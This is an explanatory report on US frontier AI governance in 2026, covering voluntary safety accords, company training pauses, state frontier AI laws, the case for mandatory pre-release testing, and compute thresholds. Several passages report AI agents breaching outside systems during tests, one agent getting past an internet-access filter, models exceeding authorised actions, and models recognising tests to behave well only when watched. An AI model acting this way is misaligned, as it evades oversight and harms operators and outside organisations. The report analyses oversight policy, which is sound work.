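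Yet within months the two leading developers did pause some of their work. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

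OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* noted that, in the same week as the Accord, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

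No regulator ordered these expensive decisions, so they are evidence against the view that a company will never slow down unless the law compels it. However, the companies stopped only after their agents had escaped, whereas Anthropic's old pledge was meant to make it stop beforehand. The companies also chose what to pause and for how long. OpenAI's September incident came 23 days after the company let its largest run go ahead.

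The Accord doesn't mention pausing, although its signatories had been discussing the idea at length. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up, and for permanent outside evaluators working inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to take such evaluators too. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, complained that the idea of pacing was gone from the text by 29 September. The text also doesn't require embedded evaluators. An annual visit from an auditor would satisfy the Accord, so two of the signatories had promised more on this point on their own than they did at the White House.

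### The case for pledges and the case against

Juan Londoño argues for the Accord in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He says companies can adapt their controls as models change, without waiting for a legislature to amend a rule. They can choose a specialist auditor who doesn't need a government licence, and the auditor may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, the audit records will help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

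Speed is another advantage. The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and if the signatories keep to their dates, each will have an auditor by the end of 2026. Illinois does not require annual audits until 2028. Involving the board also matters, because directors can overrule a manager who wants to meet a launch date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that the fourth layer is supposed to stop safety from remaining a technical matter within the engineering department. How well that works will depend on the directors. The Accord does not define an independent committee, and a founder who controls most of the shareholders' votes can replace directors who object.

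Londoño also thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the pledge, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers and a broken public promise may count as deception. The FTC could easily show that a company had claimed to have an auditor and had none, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the President, according to El Cronista, so the decision to bring a case against a signatory would be partly political.

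Londoño praises the freedom to choose an auditor, but it worries Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. The signatories did not define who is qualified to audit them, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Her objection holds even though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules.

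The history of financial auditing supports her argument. Listed companies also choose and pay their own auditors, and after the accounting scandals around Enron, Congress set up a board in 2002 to register and inspect those auditors. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, went further than Desai and called the Accord "deeply unimpressive". In her view, it lets companies define safety for themselves and has no consequences for a breach. The signatories could answer part of this criticism by agreeing on common audit standards at their regular meetings.

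Better standards would not solve two problems that Londoño raises. A new developer that never signed the accord has made no promises, and it is unclear what would happen if it ignored the four layers. The signatories do not know what the government may do to them if an audit goes badly, or whether a good audit protects them. Londoño asks whether the penalty could be a de facto ban through export controls, like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

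## Mandatory testing before release and what state laws require instead

Mandatory pre-deployment testing has four parts: a legal duty to test the model before release, a standard set by someone other than the developer, disclosure of the result to someone outside the company, and a power to stop the release if the result is bad. As of December 2026, no American law combines all four for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them, and report on each new model when they release it.

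Mandatory testing of AI models before release is usually compared to drug approval. A drug company runs its own clinical trials, but the Food and Drug Administration decides what the trials have to show, reads the data and can refuse approval. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new type of airliner meets federal safety standards before airlines may carry passengers in it. In both industries the manufacturer does most of the testing, so a government can require tests without running them itself.

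The federal measures contain some of the four parts. The 2023 Biden order required companies to report their test results but let them choose the tests and decide whether to release. Executive Order 14409 provides an outside standard and an outside reader, but only for developers that volunteer, and it includes no power to stop a release.

### Three laws from one template

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

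New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. She also negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the act's whole text with one very close to California's.

Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. He said that Congress and the President should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

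Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share one core regulatory template. Long passages of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reappear almost word for word in the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human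 oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The main duties start on different dates.

| Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a report on each new model by its release | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
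| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No such duty | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |

The main requirement in all three laws is a safety framework. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. These include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" these topics. New York's requirement is slightly stronger because the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

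The report required at release is shorter. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, its languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document companies already publish with most new models, is enough if it contains all this. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

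The developer must publish the report before or when it "deploys" the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, so early access for partners counts. The imaginary company from the earlier sections must therefore publish by 1 June, when its partners get the model, rather than at the public release on 1 July. But if the partners get the model mainly to evaluate it, that isn't deployment under any of the three laws, and the company can wait until 1 July.

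Under Illinois law, a large developer that releases a model in 2027 must summarise the assessments it made under its safety framework, but the state will not require a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one from the same companies.

### The developer writes its own standard

None of the three laws directly requires a developer to test a model. The duty arises indirectly, because a developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then do what it described. If a company writes that it will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law. If it writes that it will run such tests "where appropriate", it can be held to much less.

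A careful company that lists ten specific tests in its framework can break that framework by skipping any one of them, while a competitor with a vague framework runs little legal risk. Company lawyers therefore have a good reason to recommend the vague version. New York's requirement of detail should help somewhat, if the state enforces it. The office that administers the RAISE Act may also make rules, but the Act's only examples are additional reporting and publication requirements, which would be a weak basis for ordering tests.

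The developer can also change its standard, and has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose the imaginary company finds on 25 May that its model exceeds the danger threshold in its framework. It could raise the threshold that day, give the model to partners on 1 June, and publish the change on 24 June. The texts don't settle whether the old threshold would still bind the company before it published the change, and a state attorney general could argue that it did. But nothing in them prevents a company from lowering its standard or withdrawing a promise to pause development, as long as it publishes the change and a justification on time.

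Developers also have some say in when they must report. A "substantially modified" version of an old model needs a new report, but each company decides which modifications are substantial and must explain in its framework how it makes that decision. This discretion matters because developers update their models often.

There is a reasonable case for trusting developers this far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait. Companies also hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, which later lawmakers can use. Ziosi and colleagues think the law should be a first step and that California will have to strengthen its capacity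 to assess models.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. Agencies could start from what the best companies already do and make it a minimum for the rest. Companies would then no longer benefit from writing a vague framework. But the agency would need enough experts to tell a good test from a bad one, which is hard in AI.

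The laws do better at letting outsiders see results, though they still fall well short of a mandatory test. Outsiders get summaries written by the developer, which may not appear until the model is released, when it is too late to object. The developer doesn't have to give any state official the full results before release. It may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the type of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

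Still, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. A company that got an alarming test result and published a reassuring summary would break the law, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2026 contain no comparable ban. The ban may prove the most useful part of the state laws, since a company's employees will often know when a summary is false.

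The independent auditors required by SB 315 will check a company's compliance with the law and with its own framework. They will not test the models, though Morrison Foerster's description of SB 315 as the first law to mandate independent "safety audits of frontier AI models" could suggest that they will.

No official can use the three laws to stop a release. California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the New York and Illinois laws also rely on fines. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, so a developer that has filed it could still release a model that failed its tests.

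Suppose the imaginary company's tests show in April that its model can guide a chemist through making a nerve agent, and that users can easily get round its refusals. If the framework firmly commits the company to holding such a model back, releasing it on 1 June would break the law and risk a fine. If the framework requires only that senior managers review the results before deciding, they can still release the model after the review. The company must publish a summary of the results, possibly with the worst details redacted for public safety.

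### What lawmakers dropped on the way

Both California and New York had earlier passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch those models off (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would also have required detailed risk assessments, annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the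 development of these models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He thought the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, as the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

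Those objections are sensible, since a small model used in a hospital may do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But they apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 53 also covers only models trained with a great deal of computation, regardless of whether they are used in a hospital or an advertising agency, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenues. The biggest change was that the duties were lighter, so the burden on the industry probably mattered more to Newsom's decisions than the scope of the bills did.

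In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act that went beyond requiring disclosure. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Before deployment, the developer would have needed appropriate safeguards and a safety protocol detailing how it tested for such risks. It would also have had to record its tests and results fully enough for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction ordering a developer to stop.

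The amended Act drops the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards, the repeatable test records and the injunctions. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In November 2025, four months before the amended law dropped the ban, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 and presented New York's bill as the better model because the ban would give the public recourse against a careless company.

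The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban under strict liability, which means liability even without carelessness. That label seems too strong, because a court would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable, and a company that had tested thoroughly and fixed the problems it found would have had a good defense.

| Part of a mandatory test | The three state laws | New York's first text |
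|---|---|---|
| Duty to test before release | Indirect; the developer must run whatever tests its own framework promises | Yes, through a protocol with a detailed testing procedure |
| Standard from outside the company | No | Partly; no "unreasonable risk", with a court as the final judge |
| Outsiders see the result | A summary by the developer, at release at the latest | The developer keeps full records, with no duty to send them to anyone before release |
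| Power to stop release | No | Yes, by court order |

Even the first text would not have worked like drug approval, because a developer would have had to send the state its protocol but not its test results. In the nerve agent case, the attorney general could have gone to court before 1 June only if someone, probably an employee, had told the state the results. Otherwise the ban would have worked mainly after release, when the partners already had the model. If the company had published the weights, a court order could not have recalled them.

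### What tests can find

The case for going beyond these laws rests on four claims: that tests can find the danger, that companies will not test enough on their own, that the government can test without undue delay, and that someone must have the power to block a release. A person could accept the first two and still oppose a mandate, for example because they think the government would test badly.

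There is good recent evidence that tests can find dangers. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra sometimes attacked computer systems outside its task without being asked, and did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's internal tests of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, showed that it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the model's public release, planned for October.

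Yet the people who run such tests have serious doubts about them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Systems in which several models act on their own add many more sources of variation, and she called the result "a mess".

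Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. An unsafe model that behaves well only during tests could therefore pass a mandatory test.

These doubts weaken a reassuring result much more than a worrying one. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, it has the skill to do so, however artificial the setting. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have prompted it in the wrong way, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Even a worrying result needs careful interpretation. The British institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the findings show what the model could do without them but are little help in estimating how often the public version would do it.

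A mandatory test is therefore better suited to catching some dangerous models than to certifying that the others are safe. Customers who hear that a model passed a government test may stop taking their own precautions, a case of what Newsom, writing about model size, called a false sense of security. But the alternative to an imperfect test is often no evidence at all. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators and worked on the Carnegie report, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. As a reassuring example, Mallen pointed to fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

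Testing can also cause harm, since the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 happened during evaluations. A law that led to more testing would need rules for containing the tests, or it could lead to more such incidents.

### Whether companies test enough by themselves

The best evidence against a mandate is that OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, though no law required it to. Developers also have commercial reasons to test. A developer whose model attacks a customer's suppliers will lose that customer and may be sued.

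But OpenAI made this decision less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, when officials and journalists were watching it unusually closely. Outsiders also cannot judge whether its tests would have caught other faults. A law has to work for the least careful developer too, so one company's good conduct on one occasion does little to show whether testing should be mandatory.

OpenAI gave one outside evaluator little time to test Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model before its public release. According to SecureBio's disclosure, quoted by NPR, it reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four. According to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what models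 can do, said that other evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release and that he expects this to get worse.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, blames the imbalance of power between AI companies and evaluators. An evaluator has access only as long as the company grants it, so the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive the evaluations must be, would change this. The state laws contain no such mandate. They require a developer to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, and a developer could meet that requirement by reporting that they were involved for four days.

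Disclosure may still lead companies to allow more outside testing over time. If every company has to publish how much it allowed, customers and journalists can compare them, and four days would look bad beside a competitor's twenty. This depends on people reading the reports and caring about the difference, and it is slower than a mandate, which could set a minimum at once.

OpenAI now supports mandatory testing by CAISI, which it called for in a June 2026 policy paper. This counts against the argument that voluntary testing is enough, because OpenAI is one of the main volunteers. The paper is weaker evidence that the burden would be light, because a company of OpenAI's size can withstand delays and paperwork that might ruin a smaller competitor.

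### Whether the government could do it in time

The office OpenAI had in mind has a small budget and no permanent head. Hiring would be slow even with more money, because the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR. The claim about government capacity was the weakest of the four at the end of 2026.

Mandatory testing is easier to defend if the developer runs most of the tests, as drug companies and aircraft manufacturers do. CAISI would then choose the tests, watch some of them, repeat a few and read the results, which takes far fewer people than testing every model from scratch. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, and Congress could charge developers for testing in the same way.

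Delay is the other worry. Without holidays, twenty business days would take up 28 of the 30 calendar days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows. That would leave two days for the rest of the cycle of testing, fixing and testing again that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR.

Developers also release models quickly, and four weeks is more than a third of the time between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. A company could shorten the wait by giving the government early versions while it finished the model, but further training might change the behaviour the testers had examined. The firms that defend hospitals and banks would also have to wait for better tools. Foreign competitors might catch up, a reason President Trump gave for hesitating in May 2026.

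How much these drawbacks matter depends on which models the mandate covers. Four weeks is long for a routine update that makes a model slightly better at writing emails, but short for a model that may be able to help design a pathogen, and the company could use that time to prepare its launch. A workable law would probably need a quick first check to distinguish routine updates from potentially dangerous models. It would also need its own definition of a substantial modification, which the state laws leave to developers.

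### Whether anyone should be able to refuse

A mandatory test would have some value even if the government couldn't block a release. Officials would learn about a dangerous ability before the public could use it, and they could warn hospitals or prepare defences. A company would also be embarrassed to release a model that a public body had just described as dangerous. But the decision would stay with the managers who had promised investors a launch. If they were confident in their safeguards, they could release the model even if the testers were equally confident that the safeguards would fail.

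Industry groups' main objection was to the first RAISE text. The AI Alliance argued that developers cannot foresee every harm that people might cause with their products, and predicted that companies would simply not offer advanced models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Developers cannot foresee every harm, but that is a weak objection to a ban on unreasonable risks, because a court would be unlikely to call a company unreasonable for missing a danger that nobody could have foreseen. A bigger problem is that a company could not know in advance how a court would interpret "unreasonable". A list of specific dangerous abilities, with a test for each, would be more predictable, but it would miss any danger not on the list.

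The prediction that companies would leave is a stronger argument against a state law than against a federal one, because a developer can threaten to withhold a model from New York much more credibly than from the whole country. A national mandate would also spare companies from dealing with fifty authorities that could each stop a release. One bill in Congress would make federal testing compulsory and bar developers that did not comply from releasing covered models, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

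The fear of political abuse is harder to answer, given how the administration treated Anthropic in 2026. An official with statutory power to refuse releases could use it to punish a company that had criticised the President, or to approve a friend's dangerous model.

However, the administration took Fable 5 off the market without a testing law. The export controls it used set no agreed standard for Anthropic to meet and no deadline for the Commerce Department's decision. A statute could limit the government's power to block a release by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring the agency to give written reasons, and letting the release go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. That last rule would protect companies from slow officials, but it could also let a dangerous model through because the agency had fallen behind.

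Congress could also leave the final decision to a judge, as the first version of New York's law did. An agency that wanted to stop a release would have to show its test results to a court, and the company could bring its own experts to dispute them. This would take longer than letting an official refuse the release, and judges would have to weigh evidence that even evaluators find hard to interpret. But a President would find it much harder to use the process against a company he disliked.

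## Which companies and models the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds to decide who must obey their frontier AI laws. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most AI companies meet neither threshold. Some very capable models may also fall below the computation threshold, because a developer can use much less computation by training a small model on the output of a bigger one.

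### The two tests

All three laws apply only to foundation models. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. A model that only predicts protein shapes would probably be exempt at any size, whereas Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

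The revenue test combines the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Google's AI laboratory counts as large because of Google's advertising revenue.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also have a safety framework, provide risk summaries, report to the state on internal use, pay filing fees in New York and Illinois, and undergo audits in Illinois.

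The main fines also apply only to large frontier developers. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty only from a developer in that group. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has similar wording, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a late draft that the Illinois General Assembly published before enactment. A smaller frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would therefore break the law without risking these fines.

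The laws differ more on universities and on how closely a model must be connected to the state.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exemption | None | Academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state; the Empire AI research consortium | None |
| Required link to the state | None in the text | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | In the text only for the duty to file a disclosure statement |
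| First official report due on updating the law | 1 January 2027, on the definitions | From January 2028, on the whole act | 1 January 2029, on the whole act |

A university in Massachusetts could not use New York's exemption, which covers only institutions "in New York state". In California or Illinois, a private university that trained a frontier model might count as a large developer, because its revenue includes tuition and hospital fees. This is mostly theoretical for now, because few universities could pay for such a training run.

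### Counting the computation

A developer can count its computation from its own records. Anyone else who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training data can use a common estimate:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

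Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier model. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold, so it is a frontier model.

The formula counts only active parameters, which are the weights a model uses for each token. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time, which saves computation. A model with a trillion weights that uses 200 billion per token counts the same as the first example, so a model can have a very large total number of weights and still fall outside the laws.

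The formula covers only the first stage of training. All three laws also count "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning uses computation twice, first when the model writes an attempt at a task and again when engineers train it on the result. Writing the attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes another six. The 200-billion-parameter model is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP short of the threshold, so about 40 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would take it over.

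This calculation assumes that writing the attempts counts as training. The laws do not define "computing for" reinforcement learning, and a developer could argue that only the computation that adjusts the weights counts. The model would then need about 53 trillion tokens of practice. The laws also have no rule for abandoned trial runs or for computation used to generate artificial training data. Developers near the threshold therefore have some room to choose a counting method that keeps them below it.

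A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in March, then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and releases the improved version in September. The September version is a frontier model and needs a report. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, therefore advises companies to keep a running estimate of the compute used for every model they train, fine-tune or modify.

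### A rich laboratory with little revenue

A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but has sold almost nothing, would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment doesn't count as revenue. It wouldn't need a safety framework. If it used the model only in-house, it wouldn't have to publish the basic facts either, because that duty starts with release. If it began selling access in March 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would become a large developer in January 2028.

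The result would be different if a big company controlled the laboratory, because the parent's revenue would count. But none of the three laws defines control, so it is unclear whether an investor with 30% of the shares and two board seats would have it.

The first version of New York's law would probably have covered this laboratory. It defined a large developer by spending on computation, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That test suited this case better because lawmakers wanted to spare companies that could not afford the paperwork, and a laboratory that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to write a safety framework.

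### A small model distilled from a covered one

In distillation, engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may come close to the teacher's abilities with much less training. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the threshold.

On the most natural reading, the laws don't count the teacher's training towards the student's total. They add up the computation that goes into a model and its later modifications, and the student is a new model with its own weights. Even if the state counted the computation the teacher used to write those 10 trillion tokens, a teacher with 500 billion parameters would add only about 10^25 FLOP. The answer might change if the engineers made the student by cutting down a copy of the teacher and training it further. The student would then look like a modification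 of the teacher, and its total would include the teacher's original training run.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but lawmakers dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A New York court would therefore probably hesitate to interpret the law as covering them.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) warned that a company could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a smaller one. He suggested counting the teacher's computation toward the smaller model's total. The bypass would be only partial because the teacher is still a frontier model, so a large developer would need a safety framework for it and would have to report on the risks of using it internally. But the public would get no report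 on the smaller model, which is the one people use. If a different company did the distilling and never trained a frontier model itself, the laws would not apply to that company.

### A foreign model anyone can download

SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies or published weights. If a Chinese company with billions of dollars in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an engineer in San Diego downloads them, the company has "deployed" the model under the law because it made the model available for others to use and copy. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

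That may be true legally, but enforcement would be much harder. California would need a court with authority over the company, and publishing a file that anyone in the world can download may not be enough of a link to the state. If California won, it would still have to collect the fine from a company that might have no property in the United States.

New York's law covers models "operating" in the state, so one engineer running a model on a computer in Buffalo might be enough to bring that model under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The firm also notes that a company that only uses or hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The engineer and her employer therefore have no duties under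 the law, and the model's developer, the only company that does, may be beyond the state's reach.

The state may not even be able to tell whether the model is covered. Curl noted in December 2025, for example, that Alibaba had not disclosed how much computation it used to train Qwen, its family of open-weight models. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but the weights don't show how much data the model was trained on.

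### Fine-tuning another company's model

Curl worried about companies like Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large Qwen model for customer service, and California counted the computation Alibaba had already used to train the model, Airbnb might become a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one. California would then require it to have a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

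The definition of a frontier developer, which Curl does not discuss, offers a good answer to this worry. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computation to train it. Fine-tuning a 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/33,000 of the threshold, so Airbnb itself would have used almost none of the required computation. A state lawyer could reply that the definition refers back to the rule for counting a model's computation, which includes the original training run. But that reading fits the wording less well and would lead to an absurd result.

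The answer is less clear in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly left out the words about how much computing power the person has used and defined a frontier developer as anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. That phrase could refer to the developer's own computation or the model's total. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in the three laws materially identical, and the drafters probably meant them to be, but a fine-tuner would be safer under the California wording.

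That wording also leaves a gap. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and another uses 3 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning to turn it into a powerful hacking tool. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the finished model a frontier model. But neither company used 10^26 itself, so the model may have no frontier developer, in which case nobody would have to publish anything about it. Curl raised a similar concern that companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, might avoid the law by building on open weights.

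Curl proposes counting all the computation that went into a model but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google but not Airbnb. This would close most of the gap, although officials would have to decide what counts as substantial.

### Does training computation still measure risk?

California's legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that it wanted to alert the public to risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the revenue test was added to spare startups. In September 2025, the same committee's *SB 53* (2025) recorded that the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The bill had also stopped covering large developers' models below the computation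 threshold.

Computation is also a convenient measure because a company can plan it before training starts. The choice had some scientific support from the "scaling laws", the finding that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

Critics object that this link has weakened. Distillation passes on abilities with little computation, and better methods get more from the same computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. A month later the company released R1, built on V3 with reinforcement learning, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics tests. Models can also improve their answers by working on a question for longer, and the laws do not count that computation.

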